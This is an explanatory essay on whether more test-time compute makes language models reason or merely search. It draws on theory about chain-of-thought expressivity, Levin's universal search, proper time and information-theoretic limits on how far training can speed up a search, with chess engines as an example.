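# Does More Test-Time Compute Mean Reasoning or Brute-Force Search?

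## What counts as brute force and what as reasoning

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities learned in training. After training, developers can still adjust test-time compute, the amount of computation the model uses to answer a problem. Models usually solve more problems with more test-time compute, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result.

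Researchers disagree about whether the gain from more test-time compute comes from methods that the model learned in training and now has room to carry out, or from trying more candidates until one happens to be right. Trying more candidates requires little more than time and a way to recognise a correct answer. Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that one can, in principle, solve any problem with a checkable answer by listing the candidates and testing them in turn. A theorem prover could work this way without learning any mathematics, but the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

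### Three ways to spend the computation

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to let the model write more before it answers. This text is called its chain of thought. Each token depends on those before it, so the chain also serves as working memory. For example, the model can work out a sum on one line and use the result on the next. A variant is to give the model its finished answer and ask for a better one, repeating this several times.

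Another way is to ask the same question repeatedly. The model draws its tokens at random from its learned probabilities, so separate runs give different answers, and one must then be chosen. The best way to choose is with a verifier, a check that determines whether an answer is correct, such as a set of unit tests for a program or a proof checker for a theorem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the rule for N candidates as y* = argmax V(x, yᵢ), which means keeping the answer to problem x that has the highest score V. Where no verifier exists, majority voting keeps the most common answer. Repeated sampling is the most common form of test-time scaling, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026).

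The remaining way is to steer the search with a verifier while answers are still unfinished. A program has the model propose several next steps, scores each one, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. Unit tests are of little use on half a solution, so developers train a second model to estimate whether a step is sound. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes how such scores direct a tree search towards promising lines. Much of the literature also calls these trained models verifiers, though they make kinds of mistakes that a proof checker does not. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) report in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that many developers label a step as correct if a model, continuing from that step a fixed number of times, reaches a valid answer. This labelling takes a large amount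 of sampling, but the trained model later reduces the amount of search.

These forms do not divide neatly into long chains as reasoning and repeated samples as brute force. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent samples with series of revised answers on 30 competition mathematics problems and 167 programming problems. Independent sampling did better, even though a model revising its answers had its earlier attempts in the prompt. To test whether the longer prompts were the cause, they padded prompts with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code, but accuracy on the programming problems barely changed (62.2% without padding, 63.2% with the most). A lack of variety was the more likely cause. With earlier answers in the prompt, the models thought less and repeated themselves. In one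 series, a model's seventh and eighth answers used the same faulty shortcut and both came to 147, when the correct answer was 735.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati et al., 2026) found the same problem across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Within four rounds, 53.8% of runs had settled into a set of answers they were unlikely to leave. Switching between two models freed some of these runs, and the mixed runs then got 3.3 percentage points more answers right than independent sampling. Both studies concern whole answers revised in successive rounds rather than one unbroken chain of reasoning, and Rance and colleagues tested open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, well short of the frontier. Still, building on earlier work can mean returning to the same answers, and independent guessing can be the more productive search.

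### A scale from enumeration to strategy

In brute-force search, the solver tries candidates until one passes the verifier, in an order that doesn't depend on anything it has learned about the problem. For example, a thief might open a three-digit lock by counting up from 000. Levin's universal search extends this idea to every problem whose solutions can be checked, by running all programs in parallel and giving shorter ones more time. In guided search, the solver still tries candidates, but it uses learned probabilities to try the likely ones first. A strategy is a reusable procedure that solves a family of problems with less search.

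Strictly speaking, almost nothing a language model does is brute force. If its vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens and the answer is 20 tokens long, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, far too many for any computer to try. A model that finds the right one once in 10,000 samples is doing badly by ordinary standards, but its training has already steered it away from nearly all the others. So a critic who calls repeated sampling "brute force" has to mean guided search with weak guidance, and the disagreement is then about how much a model's success depends on its learned ordering of the possible strings and how much on the number of attempts.

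The idea that order is what matters is old. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon define a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of candidates. Their example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A generator could substitute numbers one by one, but they decline to call that intelligent. A better generator subtracts CX from both sides, subtracts B, and divides by A − C. Newell and Simon still count this as search, since it produces one expression after another until one passes the test, but the search tree has a single branch.

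The size of a search tree depends heavily on its width, the number of options at each step. If every step offers B options and the solution lies D steps deep, the tree has B^D paths. Over ten steps, reducing the options per step from ten to two cuts the number of paths from ten billion to 1,024. Brute force tries every branch, guided search tries the likely ones first, and a complete strategy leaves only one branch to take at each step.

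### Two chess programs

Chess supplies a well-measured comparison between two points on that scale. Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, examined about 60 million positions a second. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, examined about 60,000. In the match that Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, which meant looking at roughly one position for every 10,000. (Their preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), has 80,000 against 70 million, from an earlier match whose conditions drew complaints.)

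AlphaZero needs so few because a neural network guides its search. For any position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search then plays out lines of moves, favouring those with a high probability, a high estimated value and few earlier visits. During training, the results of each search shift the network's initial probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, so later searches try such moves sooner.

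The thousandfold gap is in the number of positions searched, not the amount of computation. AlphaZero had four specialised chips for running neural networks on top of the 44 processor cores that each program used, and one pass through a large network takes far more computation than Stockfish's scoring formula did. Stockfish skipped branches that could not affect the result and looked less deeply at unpromising moves, using rules that people had written and tuned. Both programs therefore did guided search, though their guidance came from different sources. AlphaZero also searches far more than a human does. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *AlphaZero* (2018), DeepMind's own summary of the work, put a grandmaster at hundreds of moves searched per decision, AlphaZero at tens of thousands and conventional engines at tens of millions.

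### Newell and Simon, and Sutton

Newell and Simon regard search as fundamental to solving problems, but deny that the amount of search shows how intelligent the solver is. They think the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. Their example asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corners. A system could try every arrangement, or it could notice that the missing corners have the same colour while every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement will work. Newell and Simon would rate a system highly for finding this argument, but they add that the search may only have moved from the space of arrangements to the space of ways of describing the board.

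They also set a limit on what intelligence can do. If solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, one solver can do better than another only by luck. Intelligence helps only if the solutions follow a pattern that the solver can detect and act on.

In 1976 they judged brute-force search a much less promising way to play good chess than it had once seemed. That was wrong, at least as a forecast, because in 1997 a machine built on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, uses this as a main example. Researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs complained that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Sutton thinks they drew the wrong conclusion. He argues that over 70 years, methods that exploit growing computation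 have beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton objects to knowledge that programmers write in by hand. In his account, knowledge that a system learns for itself is part of the approach that wins. AlphaZero therefore fits his view and Newell and Simon's equally well, because it learned for itself and what it learned reduced the search. The two views differ on a system that wins by search alone. Sutton sees a general method working as it should, while Newell and Simon would see a problem solved with little intelligence. The mathematician Terence Tao has more recently suggested the name "artificial general cleverness" for this gap between solving problems and being intelligent.

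### A cubic equation, and three meanings of "reasoning"

The steps in a single chain of thought can fall at different points on the scale between brute force and reasoning. Achille and Soatto give an example in which a language model looks for the largest root of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. The model begins with the rational root theorem, which implies that any rational root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1 is a whole number dividing the constant term. Since 120 has 16 positive divisors, there are 32 candidates, counting both signs. The model then tries candidates in turn. Substituting 1 gives 52, −1 gives 198, and 2 gives 0. It divides out (x − 2), factors the quotient into (x + 12)(x − 5), and answers 5.

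The theorem is insight, and the trials are enumeration. Here the insight saved only one trial. Someone who knew no algebra and tried whole numbers outwards from zero (0, 1, −1, 2) would have found the same root on the fourth attempt instead of the third. The theorem would have saved far more on a cubic with no whole-number root, where that person would go on forever and the solver who knows the theorem would stop after 32 failures.

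Whether this chain is "genuine reasoning" depends on which of three things the phrase means. It may refer to procedure, meaning that the steps use the structure of the problem, as they do in the cubic and in the colour argument about the dominoes. It may refer to efficiency, meaning that the solver needs few attempts. AlphaZero does well by this measure compared with Stockfish, while the cubic is too easy to tell. Or it may refer to transfer, meaning that the method works on a new family of problems. One trace cannot show whether it does. AlphaZero's record on transfer is mixed, because DeepMind used the same learning algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but trained a separate network for each, so the algorithm carried over and the learned knowledge of chess did not have to.

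Each meaning needs different evidence, and each kind of evidence can mislead in its own way. To study procedure, researchers read the chains and classify the steps, but the text may not show how the model got its answer. In the cubic example, the chain gives 12 and −5 as the pair that multiplies to −60 and adds to 7, without showing whether the model recalled them or tried alternatives. Achille and Soatto note that a model may reach a correct result even when its chain contains only dots.

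Researchers usually measure efficiency with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They can track it as k grows, or compare a reasoning model with its base model, the same model before reinforcement learning for reasoning. They can also penalise a model for the time it uses during training, or calculate how much compute a frontier system uses for each problem it solves. Memorisation makes all of these measures unreliable, since a model that has seen the answer needs only one attempt.

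Transfer tests guard against that by using families of problems absent from the training data. The most informative tests use problems that the base model fails on every attempt. Transfer tests require knowledge of what the model trained on, which the developers of the largest systems seldom publish. They also need to limit attempts, because enumeration works on unfamiliar problems too, but they often don't.

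## What an unlimited chain of thought can solve by search

The claim that a model with enough computing time can brute-force anything assumes that a chain of thought can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, and that some general search procedure finds the answer to every problem whose answers can be checked. Computer scientists have proved versions of both assumptions, but only under certain conditions, and the proofs often allow for impractically long running times.

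### What a chain adds to a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations they can do one after another. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) explains that a transformer that must answer at once cannot evaluate arbitrarily long arithmetic expressions, assuming a widely held conjecture about the difficulty of such problems. A chain of thought eases the limit because the network goes through all its layers again for every token, and a mechanism called attention lets it look up information in the earlier text, including what it has already written.

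Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute by comparing transformers with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. It is slow, but it can do any computation that a real computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if a Turing machine can decide a question in t steps, some transformer can decide it with a chain of t tokens.

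In a typical construction, each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and how the head moved. To take the next step, the network needs the symbol now under the head, so it looks back for the last token that wrote to that cell. This lookup is hard because attention computes averages, so a count of three comes out as 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/12 at the twelfth. Merrill and Sabharwal cancel the denominators with a normalisation step, so that attention can match equal counts.

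The problems a transformer can solve depend on the length of its chain. For an input of n symbols, a chain of about log n tokens (20 tokens for a million symbols) adds little or nothing. With n tokens, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. No chain length lets them solve problems that ordinary computers can't, since a Turing machine can reproduce a chain of t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps.

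Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers can solve more problems as their chains get longer. For any reasonable length r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, chains of length r(n)^(1+ε) solve some problems that chains of length r(n) cannot. For example, some problems can be solved with chains of length n^1.01, but no transformer can solve them with chains proportional to n. The result compares the best possible transformers at each length, so it doesn't show how much a particular trained model gains by writing more.

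For some problems, nobody can set the chain's length in advance. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) points out that in the constructions that cover every Turing machine, the chain runs until the network produces a special "accept" token. If the answer is no, the chain may never end. Even an unlimited chain can't decide problems that no computer can decide.

### Precision, memory and bounded context

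Unlike real transformers, Merrill and Sabharwal's use numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. Their attention also picks out only the best-matching positions, while real attention gives every position some weight. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, replaced both assumptions with more realistic ones. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is enough for their construction up to contexts of about 10³⁸ tokens. The network has to grow to compensate, but only logarithmically.

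In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) kept the whole network at a fixed size and let only its context window grow. The context window is the stretch of recent text that the network can see, and their transformer uses it as a queue that holds the Turing machine's tape. Reaching a cell can mean copying the entire tape forward, one token at a time, so simulating each step of a machine that uses s cells may take about s tokens. The table leaves out constant factors.

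| Construction | Numerical precision | Network size | Tokens for t machine steps | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | grows as log t | fixed | t | t |
| Li and Wang | fixed | fixed | t × s | s |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, plain chain | grows as log log t | depth and width grow as log t | t | t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, chain with summaries | grows as log log s | depth and width grow as log s | t | s |

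In every row, something has to grow with the problem, but a trained and released model has a fixed network and a fixed maximum window. Some people therefore object that real language models are not universal computers. Achille and Soatto call the question "hotly debated" and think the answer depends on the setting and on whether the model has tools or external memory. They cite an unpublished 2025 manuscript by Borji and colleagues, *The Illusion of Computation*, for the sceptical side.

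Strictly, the objection is right. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that can use only the last million tokens has a window of about 17 million bits, or two megabytes. If it always picks the most likely token, it must eventually either stop or repeat itself forever. So must a laptop, because its memory is also finite, though much larger.

A bounded window still allows many brute-force searches, because they need little memory even when they take a vast amount of time. Li and Wang proved that a fixed transformer with a window of length s solves exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves with about s cells of tape, however long it takes. The window has to hold only what the solver needs at one moment, and the rest of the chain can be lost. For example, a solver that tries every setting of 20 switches has to remember only the current setting and the problem. Puzzles such as Sokoban,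 where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, need only polynomial memory, but most experts believe they take far more than polynomial time.

### Levin's universal search

A transformer that can run any program could also run one that searches for other programs. Li and Wang suggest universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It represents programs as strings of bits, none of which is the beginning of another, and works in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of length ℓ, up to k bits, for 2^(k−ℓ) steps and passes any output to the verifier. It stops if the verifier accepts an output. Otherwise, it starts round k + 1, which gives every program twice as many steps.

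Suppose the only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. In round 4 they get 8, 4, 2 and 2 steps, for a total of 16, or 2⁴. With any other set of programs, round k also takes at most 2^k steps, because no program is allowed to be the beginning of another, which keeps their fractions of 2^k from adding up to more than 1.

Now let A be the fastest program for the problem, with length ℓ(A) and running time T_A(x) on instance x, including the time to check its answer. A finishes in the first round where its share reaches T_A(x), and by then the rounds together have taken at most about four times 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x) steps. Leaving out small constants, as Achille and Soatto do, the running time of universal search is

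T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x).

We can run the search without knowing A, as long as A exists, and the factor 2^ℓ(A) is the same for instances of any size. Listing answers directly has no such guarantee. If an answer is 1,000 bits long and a 30-bit program can produce it, listing answers may take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, while universal search multiplies the program's running time by 2³⁰. Levin's *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* orders the search by program length plus the logarithm of running time, because a short answer can be much harder to find than a long one.

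A 30-bit program is shorter than four characters of ordinary text, but the factor is already 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. If the program itself needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about a trillion steps. An ordinary computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in 18 minutes. A language model writing one token per step, at 100 tokens a second, would take about 340 years.

A 300-bit program fits in 38 characters, roughly one line of code, and its factor is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. No conceivable hardware could run this search, though the theorem covers it as fully as the 30-bit case. Levin stresses that almost nothing is known about the constant factors in such methods, and that simple attempts make them "completely unreasonable". He also finds it encouraging that people seem to succeed on new problems using quite general methods.

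In 1984 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of universal prediction, observed that experience could reduce the factor, as Achille and Soatto recount. A solver can learn shorter codes for programs that work, for example by reusing parts of earlier solutions, even if it has never seen the present task. If experience shortened the code of a 300-bit program to 40 bits, the factor would fall from 10⁹⁰ to about a trillion. Achille and Soatto generalize this to a solver that draws programs from a probability distribution m, for which the factor is 1/m(A), where A is the right program. If the solver gives A a probability of 1 in 10,000, the factor is about 10,000, not counting the time needed to run A. The search is then guided by training, where most of the work of finding the answer took place.

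### No verifier, no theorem

Universal search eventually outputs every string, right or wrong, if left to run, so it needs a verifier to stop at a right one. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter compares running all programs up to a certain length to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. He considers selecting the best output the difficult part.

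A proof checker can reliably verify a candidate answer. Unit tests are less reliable, because the search returns the first program that passes, which may well be a short one that handles only the tested inputs. More computing time doesn't help, because the search has already stopped. Essays and ten-year forecasts have no quick, reliable check. Achille and Soatto accept that this makes their setting narrow, since in most practical problems the solver also has to learn what counts as a good answer.

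Search can also succeed only if the problem has an answer. If no proof of a conjecture exists, a search for one can run forever, and the person waiting cannot tell whether it will never finish or needs another hour.

### Proper time

A language model samples its tokens, so it may reach an answer in a short chain by luck. The length of a successful chain can therefore be a poor measure of the work needed to solve the problem. Achille and Soatto illustrate this with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but can be inverted only by brute force. For example, a solver might be given the function's output and have to find the 20-bit input.

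A solver that tries every input in order needs up to 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and is certain to succeed. Another solver could guess the first 10 bits at random and try all settings of the other 10. This takes up to 2¹⁰ steps, about a thousand, but succeeds with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰. A solver that guessed all 20 bits would need one step and would succeed with a probability of 2⁻²⁰. Judged by the length of a successful path, the last solver looks a million times faster than the first, although none of them uses any knowledge of the function.

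Dividing the length of each path by its probability gives 2²⁰ in all three cases. Achille and Soatto call this ratio proper time and define it as

τ = min T(h)/ν(h),

where h is a path from the problem to an accepted answer, T(h) is its length, ν(h) is the probability the model gives it, and the minimum runs over all such paths. For a deterministic program every probability is 1, and proper time is just running time.

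Better guesses reduce proper time. Suppose the only route to an answer is a particular sequence of 20 tokens. For a model that gives each correct token a probability of 50%, proper time is 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million. For a model that gives each one 90%, it is about 164. Both models write the same 20 tokens when they succeed, so someone who sees only the successful chain can't tell which model wrote it.

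Search also takes fewer attempts when a solver can check partial answers. If a solver has to guess both halves of an answer, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, and can check only the whole answer, it needs about a million attempts on average. If it can check the first half separately, it needs about 1,024 attempts for each half, or about 2,048 in total. The one-way function is hard to invert because a solver can't check part of a guess this way.

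### Why sampling to the end can take for ever

Achille and Soatto show that repeated sampling can have an infinite expected running time if each chain runs until it finishes, even for a solver that usually finishes quickly. Suppose 90% of chains reach the answer in 100 steps and the rest enter a loop that never ends. The first chain then has a 10% chance of running forever, so the average running time is infinite.

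The average number of steps can be infinite even if every chain ends. Suppose 5% of chains take 2 steps, 2.5% take 4, 1.25% take 8, and so on, with the probability halving each time the length doubles. Each group adds 0.1 steps to the average, and there are infinitely many groups. These rare, enormous chains don't raise proper time. If the other 90% again succeed in 100 steps, all by the same path, proper time is at most 100/0.9, or about 111.

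Developers avoid the infinite average by limiting the number of tokens. If they stop each run after t steps and start afresh, and a run succeeds within t steps with probability F(t), the expected work is t/F(t). Setting t too low cuts off good chains, but raising it too far wastes time on hopeless ones. The best limit is usually unknown, so a standard remedy, named after computer scientist Michael Luby, is a schedule of many short runs, fewer runs twice as long, still fewer four times as long, and so on. The schedule's expected work stays within a logarithmic factor of the expected work under the best fixed limit.

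Levin tree search avoids the problem without restarting. Orseau and colleagues described it in 2018, and Achille and Soatto adapt it to language models. It keeps a collection of unfinished chains, scores each by dividing its length by its probability, and always extends the chain with the lowest score. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 90% and B with 10%. After A the chain continues forever without an answer, while after B the next token is always the answer. The search follows A at first, but each extra token raises that branch's score. The full path through B has a score of 2/0.1 = 20, and the branch through A reaches this score after 18 tokens. The search therefore finds the answer after extending A at most 18 times and B twice, for a total of 20, which equals the proper time.

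When the search ends, the length of each branch it has explored is at most τ times the branch's probability. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so the lengths add up to at most τ.

Unlike restarting, the method has to keep many unfinished chains in memory, up to τ in the worst case. Both methods need to undo or abandon attempts, which is easy with a proof or with code in a closed test environment but impossible once an agent has sent an email. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model alone is not an optimal solver, because a single chain can run without limit, but that a model inside a suitable search program can be.

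### From "can" to "does"

The theorems about transformers show that suitable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) exist. In most of the proofs, the researchers choose the weights themselves, and nothing guarantees that training would find them. Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train even on finite-state machines, which are well within their theoretical abilities.

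They also tested the gap directly by training small transformers to imitate a standard depth-first search on Sudokus. This search fills in a cell, continues until it meets a contradiction, then goes back and tries another digit. Models that wrote a single long chain failed once the chain passed a certain length. Models of the same size reliably solved very hard Sudokus if they stopped at intervals, summarised what they still needed and continued from the summary alone. Making the single-chain models larger helped, but raising their numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. The models learned a real search procedure only because the training data demonstrated it step by step. They could use it only when the context was short enough for them to handle.

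Random errors widen the gap further. The constructions above always pick the most likely token and make no errors, while a real model usually samples. Suppose a model tries to invert the 20-bit function by writing out every candidate with its check, at 50 tokens each. The full list takes 52 million tokens. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of making the model permanently lose its place, its chance of completing the list is about 2 in 10²³. Guessing whole inputs at random and starting again after each failure would take about a million short attempts, so even this simple form of repeated sampling is far better here than one exhaustive chain.

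A model that can run code can do this search more easily by writing a loop of a few lines. An ordinary computer will then try all million inputs in seconds if the function is quick to compute. Writing the loop takes some knowledge of programming but no insight into the function.

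## How learned information shortens a search

Training shortens a search by making the path to the answer more probable, so the solver tries fewer wrong paths first. Achille and Soatto express this as log speed-up = I(h:D). The speed-up is the factor by which training cuts the work, and its logarithm is base 2. I(h:D) is the number of bits of information that the training data D supply about h, the path to the solution. Ten bits make the search about a thousand times shorter, and twenty bits about a million times shorter.

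### Deriving the equation

The derivation starts from proper time, the length of a solution path divided by its probability under the model. For one particular path h,

τ(h) = T(h)/ν(h).

Probabilities can be rewritten as code lengths. An efficient code for the model's paths uses −log₂ ν(h) bits to write down h, so likely paths get short codes. If ℓ(h) stands for this length, then ν(h) = 2^−ℓ(h), and

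τ(h) = T(h) · 2^ℓ(h).

After training on D, the model gives the same path a new probability, ν(h|D), with code length ℓ(h|D). The path hasn't changed, so its length is still T(h), and

τ(h|D) = T(h) · 2^ℓ(h|D).

Dividing the old proper time by the new one cancels T(h):

τ(h)/τ(h|D) = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)).

Achille and Soatto define the difference ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D) as I_ν(h:D), the information that D supplies about h for the model ν. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the equation. They acknowledge that this is simple algebra and say the real work was finding a definition of time that made it possible.

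Suppose a solution path has 1,000 tokens and training raises its probability from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻¹². The code length falls from 40 bits to 12, so D has supplied 28 bits and the speed-up is 2²⁸, or about 268 million. Proper time falls from about 1.1 quadrillion tokens to about 4.1 million. At 100 tokens a second, the search takes 11 hours instead of 350,000 years. The change in the model may look small, however, because if it is spread evenly over the path, the probability of each correct token rises only from 97.3% to 99.2%.

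The same equation applies if the model reads D in its prompt or retrieves it from a database instead of training on it. Achille and Soatto calculate that a hint with ten relevant bits, which is only a few tokens, would make a search about 1,024 times shorter.

The derivation holds h fixed, but training can lead a model to a different path. For example, a model that writes out hundreds of steps to compute a Fourier transform might learn to call a tool that does it in one. The equation leaves out this reduction in T(h). If h₁ is the best path before training and h₂ the best path afterwards, the logarithm of the true speed-up lies somewhere between I_ν(h₁:D) and I_ν(h₂:D). Achille and Soatto expect most of the gain to come from the exponential factor rather than from skipped steps.

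### Two versions of I(h:D)

The quantity in the proof, I_ν(h:D), depends on the model, and Achille and Soatto accept that information in this sense is "subjective". Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can measure the quantity by comparing the total log-probability of the tokens in h before and after training. It can be negative, because training sometimes makes a good path less likely.

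When they first state the theorem, however, I(h:D) is the algorithmic mutual information, which doesn't depend on a model. Its definition uses Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read y. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very small K, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever x is. Up to small terms,

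I(h:D) = K(h) − K(h|D),

which is the number of bits by which D shortens the shortest description of h.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) for every string x. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that every formal system also has some number L such that the system contains no proof that any specific string has a complexity above L bits. L is often no more than a few thousand, while frontier models store terabytes.

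Achille and Soatto get from the measurable version to the uncomputable one by replacing the model with the universal prior, an ideal distribution that gives each string h a probability proportional to 2^−K(h). They use the result only as "a proxy" for the best that learning could achieve in the long run.

A real model can gain much more than this. Suppose the solution is 01 repeated 500 times, and an untrained model treats every bit as a coin toss, so it gives the solution a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Training could raise this almost to 1, a gain of nearly 1,000 bits. The ideal solver could gain at most a few dozen bits, because a program of that length prints the whole string. The real model gains more because it started with a much lower probability for the solution.

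### Why a complex source leaves more to learn

For the ideal solver, Achille and Soatto can also put a limit on how much training could ever help. Let q be the process that produces both the training examples and the solution to the new problem, with each drawn independently. The examples then carry information about the new solution only through what they reveal about q. A complete description of q takes K(q) bits, so

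log speed-up ≤ K(q).

The body of the paper states this as an equality, but its argument supports only the inequality. If a 30-bit program describes q, no amount of data can speed up the ideal solver by a factor of more than about 2³⁰, because the solver could have found q without data by trying about 2³⁰ programs.

In the extreme case, q is the universal prior, a formal version of the assumption that the world is simple. Its definition takes only a few lines, so K(q) is a small constant. Achille and Soatto show that the probability that n past solutions supply more than k bits about a new one is then at most proportional to n · 2^−k. If we ignore the constant of proportionality, a million past solutions have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of supplying more than 40 bits.

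This is compatible with the usual view in machine learning that simple patterns are easier to learn. A simple pattern takes less data to learn, but it also saves the ideal solver less work. A complex source raises the limit, but the solver may not get near it. For example, if a source contains a million random bits that no solution depends on, K(q) is large, but learning those bits doesn't help with any new problem.

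### Solvers with limited time

The limit is harder to apply to a solver with finite compute. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and a training algorithm, both of which have short descriptions, yet it ended up with a large network and superhuman play. Classical information theory appears to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, a conclusion Finzi and colleagues describe as "clearly missing the mark".

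However, K(x) ignores running time. A short program can produce AlphaZero's network, but only by playing through all the training games. A solver with unlimited time could just as well start again from the rules, but a real solver saves a great deal of time by having the results of those games in its weights. So K(q) doesn't limit how much training can speed up a real model.

Levin's measure, Kt, does take running time into account, by adding its logarithm to the program's length. The logarithm of proper time has the same form, log τ(h) = ℓ(h) + log T(h), where ℓ(h), the code length of h under the model, replaces program length.

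Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) makes slow programs less probable. Achille and Soatto use a closely related distribution, in which a path's probability is proportional to ν(h)/T(h). They prove that if a solver draws paths from this distribution and runs each one to the end, its expected total work equals the proper time. This avoids the infinite average work that repeated sampling can require. But the solver has to know how long each path will run before choosing it, and the known ways of approximating the distribution take doubly exponential time. Achille and Soatto see training a model to estimate running times as the only practical alternative to searching many paths at once.

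Even Kt can underestimate how complex data are to a solver. Pseudorandom generators expand a short secret seed into a long string that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Such a string has a small Kt because a short, fast program containing the seed produces it, but a solver without the seed can't use that program.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for solvers with limited time. Among all programs P that run within a time limit, they take the one that minimises

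|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X with its help. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, which represents the structure that a solver can learn in the time allowed. The second term is the part that still looks random. For pseudorandom strings, nearly all the information falls into the random part, and the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. In practice, Finzi and colleagues can estimate epiplexity from the area between a neural network's training-loss curve and its final level.

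Epiplexity describes a whole dataset, while I(h:D) concerns one solution. A dataset can therefore have high epiplexity and still be useless for a given problem. Finzi and colleagues don't claim that the structure a model learns will help with any particular task.

### Hilberg's law and a wrong exponent

Achille and Soatto expect the benefit of more training data to keep growing because of an empirical regularity known as Hilberg's law. Under this law, two neighbouring blocks of text, each n tokens long, share an amount of information that grows as n^β, where β is between 0 and 1. The benefit would eventually level off if people's writing came from a source with a fixed number of parameters and a limited memory.

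They illustrate this with an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. Before it produces any text, coin tosses permanently settle infinitely many yes-or-no facts. Each sentence states one of these facts. A few come up constantly but most are rare, so the text keeps mentioning new ones however long it gets. The number of different facts in n sentences grows as n^β. If β is 0.8, ten times as much text contains 6.3 times as many different facts. For a solver, the "facts" could be theorems or functions that it can use by name once it has learned them.

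Achille and Soatto extend the law to blocks of different lengths. They assume that n training tokens and a solution path of T tokens share n^β + T^β − (n + T)^β bits, leaving out a constant factor. If n is much larger than T, this becomes

log speed-up ≈ T^β − βT/n^(1−β).

The first term, T^β, is the most information that training can supply. It grows with T, so long solutions benefit more from training than short ones. The second term is the shortfall due to limited data. If L is the length of the longest path the solver will need, n must grow as L^(1/(1−β)) to keep the shortfall below a fixed number of bits.

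Achille and Soatto make a mistake when they put numbers into this formula. For natural language they use β ≈ 0.8, citing work by Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016) on compressing large collections of text. The exponent 1/(1−β) is then 5, but they use 1.25, which is 1/β, and conclude that solutions of 10,000 tokens require about 100,000 training tokens. An exponent of 5 gives 10²⁰ tokens. The journal version, published in March 2026, contains the same mistake.

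For a path of 10,000 tokens, T^β is about 1,585 bits. The table shows how far training would fall short of this.

| Training tokens | Shortfall | Search longer than at the limit by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 800 bits | 2⁸⁰⁰ |
| 10 trillion | 20 bits | about a million |
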